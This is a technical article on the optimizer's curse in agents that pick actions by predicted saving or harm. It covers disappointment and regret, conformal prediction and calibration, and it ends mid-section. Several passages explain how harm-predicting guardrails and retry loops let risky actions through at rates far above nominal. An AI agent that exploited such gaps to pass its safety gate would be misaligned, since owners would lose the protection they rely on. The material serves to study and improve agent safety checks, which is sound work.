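# The optimizer's curse in agents that choose actions by predicted safety or value

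## Choosing an action by its estimate

When someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, the result is on average worse than estimated, even if the estimates contain no systematic error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and attributed it to the selection. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate happened to be too high, and the winning estimate is usually too high. Software agents that pick actions by predicted value or safety make this kind of choice at every step.

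Take an agent that manages a company's cloud-computing account, and suppose the owner asks it to cut the monthly bill. A language model proposes some candidate actions. A learned predictor then attaches two numbers to each: an estimate of the monthly saving, and a probability that the action causes harm, meaning an outage or lost data. The number of candidates compared is the pool size N. With N = 4, the numbers (invented for illustration) might look like this:

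| Candidate action | Estimated saving per month | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Move old files to cheaper storage | $400 | 0.1% |
| Shut down idle test machines | $900 | 0.4% |
| Shrink the main database server | $1,400 | 0.8% |
| Delete disks attached to no machine | $2,100 | 6% |

A selection rule uses these predictions to choose one action. Under the highest-estimate rule, the agent chooses the action with the largest number in the middle column, so it deletes the disks. Under the harm-threshold rule, it first excludes every action whose predicted harm is 1% or more, then chooses the one with the highest estimate among the rest, so it shrinks the database server.

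Working systems use both patterns. *LCO* (2026) prompts a language model to return the index of the best of several candidate actions, or −1 if all are significantly unsafe. The guardrail in *DreamGuard* (2026) scores a proposed action for immediate hazard and for risk accumulated over earlier steps, then passes, holds or blocks it. Such a guardrail evaluates one proposal at a time, but if a blocked agent keeps proposing actions until one passes, the rejected proposals are also part of the candidate pool.

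Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested a gate with exactly that retry loop in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026). With GPT-5.6-Terra as the agent, the gate raised safety adherence on digital office tasks from 72.5 to 78.3 points out of 100 but lowered task completion from 89.8 to 85.2. In simulated household tasks with the same gate, the action failure rate rose from 6.1% to 12.7%. The predictors could also reach good overall accuracy while missing many of the risky actions, because most actions carry no risk and are easy to classify correctly. These results don't isolate the optimizer's curse, since the agents also used the predictions poorly, but they do show that a predictor's overall accuracy is weak evidence about the safety of the actions the gate lets through.

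### Disappointment and regret

An action's estimated value is V, and its true value, μ, is what the action is worth on average when the agent takes it. A single outcome can be above or below μ by luck.

An estimate V is unbiased if, for any fixed true value μ, it equals μ on average (E[V | μ] = μ). A predictor is calibrated if, among all the actions given the same prediction, the average outcome matches that prediction. For example, of the actions with a predicted 1% chance of harm, one in a hundred causes harm. Estimates can be unbiased without being calibrated. Suppose every action in a pool saves $1,000 and the estimates scatter evenly around that figure. The estimates are unbiased, but an action estimated to save $1,600 still saves only $1,000, so taking any of the high estimates at face value overstates the savings.

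Two quantities describe how a choice turned out. With i* for the chosen action:

- disappointment = V(i*) − μ(i*), the estimate of the chosen action minus its true value;
- regret = max μ − μ(i*), the true value of the best available action minus that of the chosen one.

Regret compares two true values, not estimates. Terminology varies in the literature. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) uses "regret" for what Smith and Winkler call "disappointment".

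A short proof connects the two. Let b be the action that is truly best. Then

V(i*) − μ(i*) = [V(i*) − V(b)] + [V(b) − μ(b)] + [μ(b) − μ(i*)].

The first bracket cannot be negative, because i* has the highest estimate. The second averages zero if the estimates are unbiased, and the third is the regret. So expected disappointment is at least as large as expected regret, and neither can be negative. This rearranges the proof in Ben-Haim's notes. For predicted harm the signs flip, and the concern is that the true probability of harm is higher than predicted. An action can pass the threshold because it is safe or because the predictor underestimated its danger.

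Disappointment can occur even when the agent chooses the best action. If three actions are equally good, for example, regret is zero whichever one the agent chooses. But if the errors in its estimates are independent and normally distributed, the highest estimate still exceeds the true value by 0.85 standard deviations on average.

Suppose instead that one action would save $1,300 and another $1,000, and that the estimates have independent normal errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of $300. The agent picks the better action 76% of the time. In those cases regret is zero, but the estimate is still too high by about $87 on average. Over all cases, expected disappointment is about $132 and expected regret is about $72.

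Smith and Winkler simulated the three-action version with unequal true values. When the true values were one standard deviation apart, the best action had the highest estimate 73% of the time, and expected disappointment was 0.54 standard deviations. When they were two standard deviations apart, the figures were 92% and 0.21. These numbers come from *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). The 2006 paper gave expected disappointment as 0.22 and 0.05, which was too low because of an error in the simulation, and the old numbers still circulate.

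Andrew Gelman, a statistician, points out in his blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is in the over-optimistic estimate, not in bad decisions. If the agent must take one of the four actions in the table, and nobody uses the estimate for anything else, disappointment adds no loss beyond the regret.

Safety decisions are rarely like that. The agent may shrink the database server because the predicted chance of harm, 0.8%, is below the 1% limit. Suppose the actions that pass this limit in fact cause harm 3% of the time. Over 1,000 of them, the owner has accepted at most 10 incidents and gets about 30. Each action may have been the best in its pool, but if the owner had known the real rate, they would have preferred to do nothing or to let an engineer look first. The 1% limit on predicted harm also differs from the error tolerance α, the rate of harm the owner is willing to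 accept. Setting them equal assumes that the predictor is right about the actions the agent ends up taking.

### From oil leases to decision analysis

Oil companies ran into the problem early. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, examined why the industry had earned so little on drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico, which companies bought in sealed-bid auctions. They estimated that the Gulf had paid less than the local credit union, excluding the cheap land from before 1950. They argued that a company tends to win the tracts it has overvalued, so its estimates can be right on average over all the tracts it bids on and too high on the ones it gets. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) restates this explanation and supports it with a formal model.

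This is the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) distinguishes two versions of it. In the harsher version, the winner pays more than the tract is worth and loses money. In the milder one, the tract is worth less than the winner's expert estimated, but the winner may still profit. The field evidence for outright losses is mixed. Thaler reports one analysis of 1,223 Gulf leases that found an average loss of $192,128 per lease, and another that found profits in the same sales, using a lower discount rate and different assumptions about oil prices. The second analysis still found that 12 of 18 major bidders would have done better by bidding less.

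The optimizer's curse resembles the milder version in that both come from taking the maximum of noisy estimates, but it needs no auction. In an auction for oil rights, many bidders estimate the value of one tract, and the bidding selects the most optimistic bidder. The cloud agent makes one estimate for each of N actions and picks the action with the highest estimate itself. It has no rivals and pays no price, so it doesn't face the bidder's dilemma of either bidding low and losing the tract or bidding high and overpaying.

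In 1974, Brown applied that arithmetic to a single firm. He argued that if managers consider many investment projects and fund a few, revenues from the funded projects will tend to fall below projections, even when the projections are unbiased across all the projects considered. Harrison and March generalized this in 1984 under the name "postdecision surprise", the gap between what a decision maker expected and what happened. They showed that decisions with great uncertainty or many alternatives lead to disappointment. In Thaler's example, a university department that interviews more candidates for a post hires a better person, but that person is also more likely to fall short of expectations.

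In 2006, Smith and Winkler named the optimizer's curse, gave it a general treatment for decision analysis, and proposed a Bayesian correction. Gelman recounts that he, Rogard and Lu, working independently, published an overlapping analysis of decision trees a year later.

### Calibration data and split conformal prediction

The predictor's developer needs three sets of labelled cases. The developer uses training data to fit the model, and calibration data, which are n further cases kept out of training, to set thresholds or error bounds. Test data, also called holdout data, are used only to check the finished system.

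Bounds from calibration data apply to a new case if the old cases and the new one are exchangeable, which informally means that the sequence is equally likely to appear in any order (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable. The action an agent has just chosen is generally not exchangeable with the calibration cases, because the agent picked it for its high estimate.

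Split conformal prediction is the standard way to turn calibration data into an error bound. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the procedure, which for the cloud agent's savings estimates goes as follows:

1. Choose a score that grows with the error. Here, the estimated saving minus the actual saving.
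2. Compute the score for each of the n calibration cases and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Take the adjusted quantile q̂, which is the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With n = 500 and α = 10% this is the 451st score.
4. For a new action, form the set of all outcomes whose score would be at most q̂. Here, that is every saving of at least V − q̂.

If the 451st score is $350, an action with an estimate of $1,400 gets the set "at least $1,050". The set contains the true outcome when the new action's score is among the lowest 451. Under exchangeability that score is equally likely to take any of the 501 ranks, so, ignoring ties, this happens with probability 451/501, just over 90%. Rank 450 would give 89.8%, so the procedure uses n + 1 and rounds up. In general the set contains the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

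This argument holds even if the predictor is bad, though a bad predictor produces large scores and therefore wide, uninformative sets. The argument depends on the calibration cases, whose scores must represent the scores that arise when the system is in use, as *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) states.

The guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over new cases and possible calibration sets. Coverage with any one calibration set can be slightly above or below the target; with n = 1,000 and a 90% target, Angelopoulos and Bates find that it typically falls between 88% and 92%. Coverage can vary more between kinds of cases. In their example, the sets are always right for 90% of people and always wrong for the other 10%, which still satisfies the 90% guarantee. Conditional coverage, a stronger property, would require 90% coverage for every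 kind of case separately, and in general no method can guarantee it.

Coverage is an especially poor measure of a procedure's ability to detect harm when harm is rare. If 1% of ordinary actions cause harm, a procedure that returns "no harm" for every action has 99% coverage but detects none of the harmful actions.

### Steps for a builder or an assessor

1. Size the problem. Expected disappointment depends on the pool size, the noise in the estimates and the spread of the true values.
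2. Find out which cases lie behind any reported error rate or calibration curve. Ordinary actions and chosen actions can give very different answers.
3. Identify every surrogate, that is, every learned model that stands in for a costly or dangerous real evaluation, and measure how hard the agent or its training optimizes against it.
4. Do the same for the harm predictor, particularly if the agent plans several steps ahead under it.
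5. Strike out the guarantees that no method can give without further assumptions.
6. Shrink noisy estimates towards what is typical before comparing them.
7. Calibrate the predictor to the agent's own rule. Decision calibration asks that predictions be right on average over the cases in which the agent takes each particular action.
8. Limit the search. A builder who has a reference policy, a known way of acting with data and a known risk, can cap how many times more often the agent takes an action than that policy does. This multiple is the likelihood ratio, and its cap is β.
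9. Set conformal thresholds for the actions the agent selects, not for average ones.
10. Keep count of how often the same calibration data have served to adjust the agent.
11. Run a selection-aware audit: let the agent choose as it would in use, and check only what it chose.
12. Decide from the results which actions the agent may take on its predictions alone.

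## How much the chosen action falls short of its estimate

The proof in the previous section is a form of Smith and Winkler's theorem that expected disappointment is never negative when estimates are unbiased. It does not assume that the errors are normal, independent or equally noisy. The blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that expected disappointment is zero only if the truly best action is certain to have the highest estimate.

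*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) shows that disappointment is regret plus the amount by which the winning estimate exceeds the true value of the best available action. In the earlier example of two actions worth $1,300 and $1,000, this excess is $60 of the $132 disappointment. If the owner only lowers the reported figure for the winner, the forecast improves but the regret stays the same, because the agent still takes the same action.

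### Equal true values and independent errors

The size of the expected disappointment depends on how the errors are distributed, and the theorem does not specify it. In the simplest case, N equally good actions have estimates with independent normal errors of standard deviation σ. The highest estimate is below a level v only if all N estimates are, so if each is below v with probability F(v), the highest is below v with probability F(v)^N. The expected disappointment is the mean of the highest estimate minus the actions' common true value.

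| Pool size N | Expected disappointment | Upper bound σ√(2 ln N) | Expected disappointment if σ = $300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85σ | 1.48σ | $254 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 2.15σ | $462 |
| 30 | 2.04σ | 2.61σ | $613 |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 3.03σ | $752 |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 3.72σ | $972 |

For pools of 10 to 10,000, the spreadsheet formula NORM.S.INV((N − 0.375)/(N + 0.25)) gives the multiple of σ to within 1%.

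The bound in the third column has a short derivation. Call the largest error in the pool M. For any positive t, exp(tM) is at most the sum of exp(t × error) over all N actions, and each term of that sum averages exp(t²σ²/2) when errors are normal. Jensen's inequality says that exp(t·E[M]) is at most the average of exp(tM), so

exp(t·E[M]) ≤ N·exp(t²σ²/2), and therefore E[M] ≤ (ln N)/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln N)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln N). Disappointment is the error of one action in the pool, so it can't exceed M. The bound therefore also covers correlated normal errors and pools in which the true values differ. If some actions have noisier estimates than others, σ has to be the largest of the errors' standard deviations.

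The expected disappointment grows slowly with the number of candidates because large normal errors are rare. The probability that a single error exceeds v falls roughly as exp(−v²/2σ²), and the largest of N errors is near the level that each error has a 1 in N chance of exceeding. Going from 10 candidates to 100 adds 0.97σ to the expected disappointment, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.73σ. When the actions are equally good, considering more of them raises the winning estimate but not the true value of the chosen action.

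### What changes the size

Differences between the true values reduce disappointment, because noise is then less likely to change the ranking. For three actions whose true values lie a distance Δ apart, the corrected table by Smith and Winkler gives these figures, with Δ and disappointment in units of σ:

| Separation Δ | Chance of choosing the best action | Expected disappointment, corrected | Figure in the 2006 paper |
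|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 1.6 | 87% | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 2.0 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 3.0 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.00 |

At Δ = 1.6, the true disappointment is more than three times the value in the original figure, so a reader relying on that figure would wrongly conclude that modest separation nearly removes the problem. The December 2019 version of Ben-Haim's notes still reproduces the uncorrected figure.

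True values in a real pool are rarely evenly spaced. Suppose they scatter normally with standard deviation τ, independently of the errors. The estimates then scatter with standard deviation √(σ² + τ²), and on average a share σ²/(σ² + τ²) of the winner's lead over the average action is error. Writing c for the multiple of σ in the first table (1.54 for N = 10, for example), this gives

expected disappointment = c·σ²/√(σ² + τ²).

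With σ = $300, τ = $400 and ten candidates, the winning estimate is on average $769 above the typical action in the pool. About $492 of that is real and $277 is disappointment. With 100 candidates, the gap grows to $1,254, of which $803 is real. The wider search finds a better action on average in this case, but 36% of the apparent advantage is still disappointment.

Positive correlation between the errors reduces the average disappointment, and negative correlation increases it. Smith and Winkler give an example, which Ben-Haim reproduces, with two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the chosen estimate is too high 75% of the time, because only one of the two needs to be too high. If the errors always coincide, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time, and the average disappointment is zero.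 For normal errors where every pair has correlation ρ, the figures in the first table are multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At N = 10, a correlation of 0.5 reduces 1.54σ to 1.09σ, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 0.49σ.

An error shared by every action adds the same amount to every estimate, so it doesn't change the ranking, but it can change a go/no-go decision. Suppose the cloud agent's predictor uses an old price list and overstates every saving by $200. The agent still picks the same action as it would with correct prices. But if its owner has told it to act only when the estimated saving exceeds $1,000, an action whose estimate has no other error now passes if it saves just over $800. Similarly, a predictor that halves every probability of harm doesn't change which action looks safest, but a 1% limit then admits actions with a true risk of almost 2%. Shared errors may average out across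 many predictors, but that doesn't help an owner who has only one.

Unequal noise has a different effect because it changes which action the agent chooses. If ten actions have the same true value, but nine have typical errors of $100 and one has typical errors of $500, the noisy action has the highest estimate about 38% of the time, compared with 10% if the noise were equal. When it does, its estimate is about $490 too high. Even if it is worth $200 less than each of the others, it has the highest estimate about 24% of the time. The noisy action will often be an unusual one, since a learned predictor's errors tend to be larger for actions unlike those in its training data.

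Finally, errors may have heavier tails than the normal distribution, meaning very large errors are more common. The next table compares three error distributions with the same standard deviation σ, again for equal true values and independent errors. The Laplace distribution has moderately heavy tails, and Student's t with three degrees of freedom has much heavier ones.

| Pool size N | Normal | Laplace | Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom |
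|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54σ | 1.58σ | 1.46σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 3.18σ | 3.6σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 4.80σ | 8.0σ |

At N = 10 the three are almost indistinguishable, so a builder who tests the agent only on small pools will not see the difference. At N = 1,000 the heaviest tails more than double the disappointment, and the bound σ√(2 ln N) no longer holds. Occasional gross mistakes have a similar effect. If a predictor misreads one action in 500 and overstates its saving by $5,000, the chance that the pool contains a misread action rises from 2% at N = 10 to 86% at N = 1,000. When the pool does contain one, the agent will nearly always choose it.

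### Taking the first action above a bar

Many agents consider one action at a time and take the first whose estimate exceeds a threshold, rather than comparing a whole pool. In *The Satisficer's Curse*, Marks (2013) named the resulting overvaluation and called it more general than the winner's curse and the optimizer's curse. It arises even with a single candidate, because an unbiased but noisy estimate is, on average, higher than the true value in the cases where it exceeds the threshold.

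Actions with lower true values pass a fixed bar less often, but when they do pass, their estimates are too high by a larger amount on average. With a bar of $1,000 and normal errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of $300, an action worth $1,300 passes 84% of the time, and its estimate is then $86 too high on average. An action worth $700 passes 16% of the time, and its estimate is then $457 too high on average.

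Underestimated harm is dangerous when an agent can keep proposing actions until one passes a harm limit. Suppose every available action has a true 2% chance of causing harm, the limit on predicted harm is 1%, and the predictor's errors are normal on a logarithmic scale, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of two. No action should pass, but each has a 16% chance of passing. If the agent proposes ten actions with independent errors, the probability that at least one passes is 82%.

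If the owner raises the bar, the accepted actions are better but the disappointment is larger. Suppose the average proposal saves $500, with τ = $400 and σ = $300 as before. At a bar of $1,000, accepted actions have an average estimate of $1,262 and an average true value of $988. At a bar of $1,500, the averages are $1,687 and $1,259, so disappointment grows from $274 to about $427. These figures don't depend on how many proposals the agent rejected first, provided the proposals are independent draws from the same source. Raising the bar increases disappointment, as increasing N does when the agent compares a whole pool.

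How high should the bar be? Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, derived the answer for a manager who compares new projects with a status quo of known value. When values and errors are both normal,

bar = status quo + (σ²/τ²) × (status quo − average new option).

If the cloud agent's owner wants an action only when its expected saving is at least $1,000, that figure replaces the value of the status quo, and the agent should require an estimate of at least $1,281. In Rasmusen's example, the status quo is worth 100, the average new policy is worth 90, and τ is 15. The minimum estimate is then 110 if the error is 15, and 171 if the error is 40. The margin is needed because the manager knows the value of the status quo but has only noisy estimates of the alternatives. Rasmusen notes that the reason for the margin would disappear if the manager also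 had to estimate the status quo.

Owners may instead try to find the bar from experience, by measuring the average shortfall of the actions the agent took and subtracting it from future estimates. *Naive Calibration* (2022) analyses an entrepreneur who does this with records of accepted projects only. The estimates in those records look biased even when estimates are unbiased over all projects, so she raises her threshold. This makes the apparent bias larger, and she raises the threshold again. In the cloud example, the first correction moves the bar from $1,000 to $1,274. The shortfall at the new bar is $356, and repeated corrections settle at a bar of about $1,390. The agent then rejects actions with estimates between $1,281 and $1,390, which are worth taking on average.

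### Estimating the size in practice

A builder can make a first estimate of the shortfall from five quantities: the number of actions in the pool, the total error, the part of that error specific to each action, the spread of true values, and how heavy the tails are.

1. Count N. It includes every candidate whose estimate could have decided the choice, so candidates that an earlier filter dropped because of their predictions count too. Ten rewordings of one action count as roughly one, since their errors nearly coincide. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same optimistic bias for decisions that minimize average cost over a data sample. If such a decision is a continuous quantity, such as the size of a server, there is no N to count and the builder has to measure disappointment directly.
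2. Measure σ, leaving out luck. Suppose the gap between estimated and realized savings has a standard deviation of $500, and repeated runs of one action vary by $400. If the two sources are independent, σ is √(500² − 400²) = $300.
3. Separate the shared error from the part specific to each action. This requires outcomes for at least two actions from the same pool, from a sandbox if necessary. The difference between their two errors contains no shared part. If it has a standard deviation of $300, dividing by √2 gives an action-specific error of $212, which corresponds to ρ = 0.5.
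4. Find the spread of true values τ. Subtract the variance of the action-specific error from the variance of the estimates within a pool, and take the square root.
5. Put the action-specific error into the formula for expected disappointment. With $212, τ = $400 and N = 30, the result is about $203. If the agent applies a bar, the shared error comes on top.
6. Compare the largest observed errors with what a normal distribution predicts. A sample of 200 errors says little about the one-in-a-thousand error that decides a pool of 1,000.

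A more direct method uses two independent estimates of each action, A and B. The agent chooses by A, and the builder averages A minus B over the chosen actions. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that this average is an unbiased estimate of the disappointment if B is unbiased and its errors are independent of A's. Splitting the data to get A and B makes both noisier. Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost precision by swapping the two halves and averaging the results. In simulated experiments with two treatments, Berman and colleagues found that cross-fitting removed the bias best when the treatments were equal or close, and that the uncorrected estimate did best when they were far apart. The ordinary bootstrap, which repeats the selection on resampled copies of the data, is unreliable when the best options are nearly tied, which is also when disappointment tends to be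 largest.

These calculations can be wrong if σ is estimated from ordinary cases. In the earlier pool with nine errors of $100 and one of $500, the expected disappointment is about $284. If the noisy kind of action makes up only 1% of the builder's records, because people seldom take it, the pooled σ is $111 and the first table gives an expected disappointment of $171.

A predictor's errors can also be systematic. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulates assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no policy could raise employment above what random assignment achieves. The standard method, which evaluates the policy with a predictive model, still reported stable gains of around 60%. The paper also constructs a case in which the reported gain is spurious even though the model is accurate and calibrated on held-out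 data, the historical assignment is random, and separate models choose and evaluate the policy. The cause there is regularization, the penalty that keeps a model from overfitting. It introduces a bias that is small on the historical data but can be large on the decisions a new policy favours, and a second model trained the same way can have the same bias. For a cloud agent, estimate B should therefore come from measured outcomes of the actions, not from another model's predictions.

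## Why calibration on ordinary data fails on chosen actions

A developer usually checks a predictor on holdout data, which record how people or earlier software acted. Once the agent is in use, the errors that matter are those on the actions it chooses. Its selection rule therefore changes the distribution of relevant cases, even if the servers, candidate actions and predictor are the same as during the test. A monitor that compares this month's candidate actions with last month's will miss this change because it appears only among the chosen actions.

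### A calibrated harm score

Suppose the cloud agent's harm predictor gives every candidate action a 1% probability of harm, but 90% of the candidates are routine and cause harm 0.1% of the time, while 10% are unusual and cause harm 9.1% of the time. The average harm rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 9.1% = 1%, so the score is calibrated. Among 10,000 actions from ordinary data, the developer should expect the predicted 100 incidents, with 9 from routine actions and 91 from unusual ones.

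An agent that always picks unusual actions causes harm 9.1% of the time. It doesn't need any information about the danger to do this. It is enough that the unusual actions tend to have the highest estimated savings, which is likely if the predictor's errors are larger for them. Weaker preferences also raise the harm rate:

| How the agent chooses | Share of chosen actions that are unusual | Harm rate |
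|---|---|---|
| At random | 10% | 1.0% |
| Highest estimate among ten equally good actions, one of them unusual and with errors of $500 instead of $100 | 38% | 3.5% |
| An unusual action whenever ten random candidates include one | 65% | 6.0% |
| An unusual action whenever 30 random candidates include one | 96% | 8.7% |
| Always an unusual action | 100% | 9.1% |

More calibration data would only let the developer measure the 1% more precisely. Recalibration adjusts scores to match observed frequencies, and the score already matches them, so recalibrating would change nothing.

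Calibration concerns only the average over all cases that share a score. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) uses two standard measures of miscalibration. Expected calibration error is the average gap between prediction and observed frequency, weighted by how common each score is. Maximum calibration error is the largest gap at any score. Both are zero for the cloud agent's predictor. But the agent chooses among actions with the same harm score by their estimated savings, which neither measure takes into account.

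Differences in true risk among cases with the same score produce what statisticians call grouping loss. In *Calibrating sufficiently*, Tasche (2021) attributes it to information in the features that the predictor does not fully use, and warns that developers can easily overlook it. In this example, grouping loss hardly affects the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for harm, 0 for no harm). The predictor that gives everything 1% has a Brier score of 0.0099. A predictor that correctly gave routine actions 0.1% and unusual ones 9.1% would have a score of 0.0092, only 7% better. But with this second predictor, a 1% limit would exclude every unusual action and cut the agent's harm rate to 0.1%.

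Calibration does justify a rule that depends only on the predicted probability of harm. If an incident loses the owner 99 times what a harmless action gains, acting produces a net gain on average when the probability of harm is below 1%. Rothblum and Yona set out the standard result that, with a perfectly calibrated predictor, the best such rule applies this threshold directly to the predictions. The result doesn't cover an agent that also ranks actions by saving. For miscalibrated predictors, Rothblum and Yona derive a more cautious threshold from the size of the calibration error, but that error is zero here, so their method would add no safety margin.

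### How much the error rate can grow

Suppose a developer tunes a predictor so that its error rate on ordinary cases equals the error tolerance α. An error might be a harmful action that passes the limit, or a saving that falls outside its prediction set. The agent draws N candidates independently from the same source as those cases and chooses the one with the highest estimate.

For a particular action, let F be the probability that a random candidate has a lower estimate. The agent chooses this action if it comes up in one of the N draws and the other N − 1 candidates all have lower estimates, which happens with probability F^(N−1). Ignoring ties, the agent therefore takes the action

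N·F^(N−1)

times as often as a reference policy that takes one random candidate. This is the likelihood ratio, and since F is at most 1, it is at most N. With N = 100, the ratio is close to 100 for the very highest estimates, 37 at the 99th percentile, 0.6 at the 95th, and practically zero at the median. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) treats ties by distinguishing the probability of a strictly lower estimate from that of a lower or equal one. A builder can estimate both by drawing more candidates from the reference policy, although the ratio calculated from them is generally biased in finite samples.

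The error rate on chosen actions is the average, over ordinary cases, of the likelihood ratio multiplied by 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The ratio never exceeds N, so the error rate never exceeds Nα. The chosen action can be an error only if at least one of the N candidates is, which gives a slightly lower ceiling of 1 − (1 − α)^N. This second ceiling holds however the agent picks from the pool, so it also applies to the harm-threshold rule.

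| Error rate on ordinary cases | Ceiling for N = 10 | Ceiling for N = 100 | Ceiling for N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 65% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

A predictor that errs on one action in a thousand can thus err on nearly one in ten chosen actions when the agent chooses from N = 100 actions. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026, preprint) gives a construction that reaches the ceiling. In it, all actions are worthless, and the predictor overrates a share α of them and is right about the rest. The agent then takes an overrated action whenever the pool contains one.

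A similar bound applies to groups of cases. If a group makes up a share δ of ordinary cases and has an error rate e, it contributes δ·e to the overall rate α, so e can be at most α/δ. With α = 1% and δ = 10%, the limit is 10%. The unusual actions in the earlier example have an error rate of 9.1%, close to this limit. If the group makes up only 1% of cases, every action in it could cause harm without raising the overall rate above 1%. If an agent takes only actions from the group, in their usual proportions, the likelihood ratio for those actions is 1/δ, so this bound, like the earlier one, multiplies α by the largest likelihood ratio.

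How close an agent comes to the ceiling depends on where the errors are. With α = 0.1% and N = 100, the error rate on chosen actions is

- practically zero if all the errors are among actions with below-median estimates;
- 0.1% if errors are unrelated to the estimates;
- 1% if they are spread evenly over the top tenth of estimates;
- 9.5% if they are exactly the top 0.1% of estimates.

The overall error rate is the same in all four cases.

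A developer could try to make the ordinary error rate so low that even the ceiling is acceptable. With N = 100, a ceiling of 1% errors among chosen actions requires an ordinary error rate of about 0.01%. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 30,000 labelled ordinary cases with no errors. Ma and Zhao instead propose auditing the chosen actions directly, which takes far fewer cases.

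The bound Nα also assumes that the candidates come from the same source as the holdout data. If the agent proposes a kind of action absent from the records, the likelihood ratio is unbounded, and the ordinary error rate gives no information about that action. Even within the records, no method can rule out concentrated errors for every possible group without further assumptions.

Conformal bounds have the same weakness when their guarantee is marginal. Ma and Zhao used 120 labelled cases to set a lower bound on each candidate's true value, with a nominal 20% chance that the true value would fall below it. The bound met that rate on random candidates, but for the candidates the predictor ranked first, the true value fell below the bound up to 99% of the time.

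### Accurate predictors that choose badly

Developers often report a predictor's accuracy as R², the share of the variation in true values that the predictions explain. Perfect predictions have an R² of 1. Ma and Zhao give a simple example in which a predictor's R² is close to 1, but relying on its predictions leads to the worst possible choice.

Suppose an agent chooses among 1,000 actions, half of them worth 1 and half worth 0. The predictor is exactly right about 999 of them but gives one worthless action an estimate of 1.1. Its R² is 0.995, but the agent picks that action because it has the highest estimate. Conversely, if two actions are worth 0 and 1 and the predictor gives them estimates of 0 and 3, its R² is −7, but the agent picks the better one.

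Two predictors with the same mean squared error can also lead an agent to choose different actions. Suppose one action in a pool of 100 saves $1,000 and the other 99 save nothing. Predictor A is off by $200 on every action, in either direction. It estimates the good action at $800 or more and every other action at $200 or less, so the agent picks the good one. Predictor B is right about every action except a worthless one that it estimates at $2,000, so the agent picks the worthless one. Both predictors have a mean squared error of 40,000, but regret is zero with A and $1,000 with B.

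These constructions prove that accurate predictions don't guarantee good choices, but they don't show how often accurate predictors choose badly in practice. Ma and Zhao studied this on three tasks in which the true value of every candidate was known: two searches for good settings of a machine-learning model, with 1,152 and 576 candidates, and a search over 15,625 neural-network designs. They fitted 432 predictors and measured how closely ranking them by R² matched ranking them by the regret of their choices at N = 100. The rank correlation was between 0.59 and 0.80 on the two smaller tasks. On the neural-network task, it was 0.38 when the training data were representative and 0.33 when they came only from the worse half of the designs.

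The ordinary error rate was no more reliable. Two linear models, fitted in the same way to the task with 576 candidates, overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates by more than the tolerance. With N = 1,000, the first never overrated its chosen candidate by that much, and the second always did. In 1,000 draws from 576 candidates, some of the few that a model ranks highest nearly always appear, so the outcome depended on whether the model overrated those few. Other predictors overrated up to 33% of random candidates, but their failure rates still fell to zero as N grew.

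The ordinary rate can therefore overstate or understate the risk. Ma and Zhao measured the risk for several hundred combinations of predictor and pool size, and it never exceeded the ceiling 1 − (1 − α)^N. The tasks involved model settings and network designs rather than harmful actions, and the experiment code was not public when the preprint appeared.

### Four common defences of predicted gains

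The same problem affects published estimates of what a decision rule would achieve. Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* for papers that fit a model to data, use it to optimize decisions, and report the resulting improvement. A language model narrowed 875 search results to 111, and the researchers kept 55 after reading them. Of these, 53 calculated the improvement from a predictive model, and 35 of the 53 used the same model that had chosen the decisions. The sample covers only papers in one journal that present an improvement as a main result, so it doesn't measure how common the practice is elsewhere.

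Many of the papers gave no reason for trusting the predicted gains. Bastani and colleagues group the reasons they did find into four:

- the model is accurate on held-out data, stable across subsamples and calibrated (25 papers cited accuracy, 19 stability and 7 calibration);
- the historical decisions were random;
- the model family is rich enough to contain the true relationship;
- one sample trains the model that chooses, and a separate sample trains the model that evaluates (4 papers).

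They then construct one case in which the gain is false even though only the third defence fails, and another in which all four defences hold.

The first case uses a misspecified model, one too simple for the true relationship. Suppose the agent removes a share t of a cloud server's capacity. The saving rises in proportion to t until it reaches $1,000 at 99%, then drops steeply to zero at 100%, where the server no longer works. The developer has unlimited data, spread evenly over all values of t, and fits a straight line through the origin. The line predicts the largest saving, $995, at t = 100%, so the agent removes all the capacity and saves nothing.

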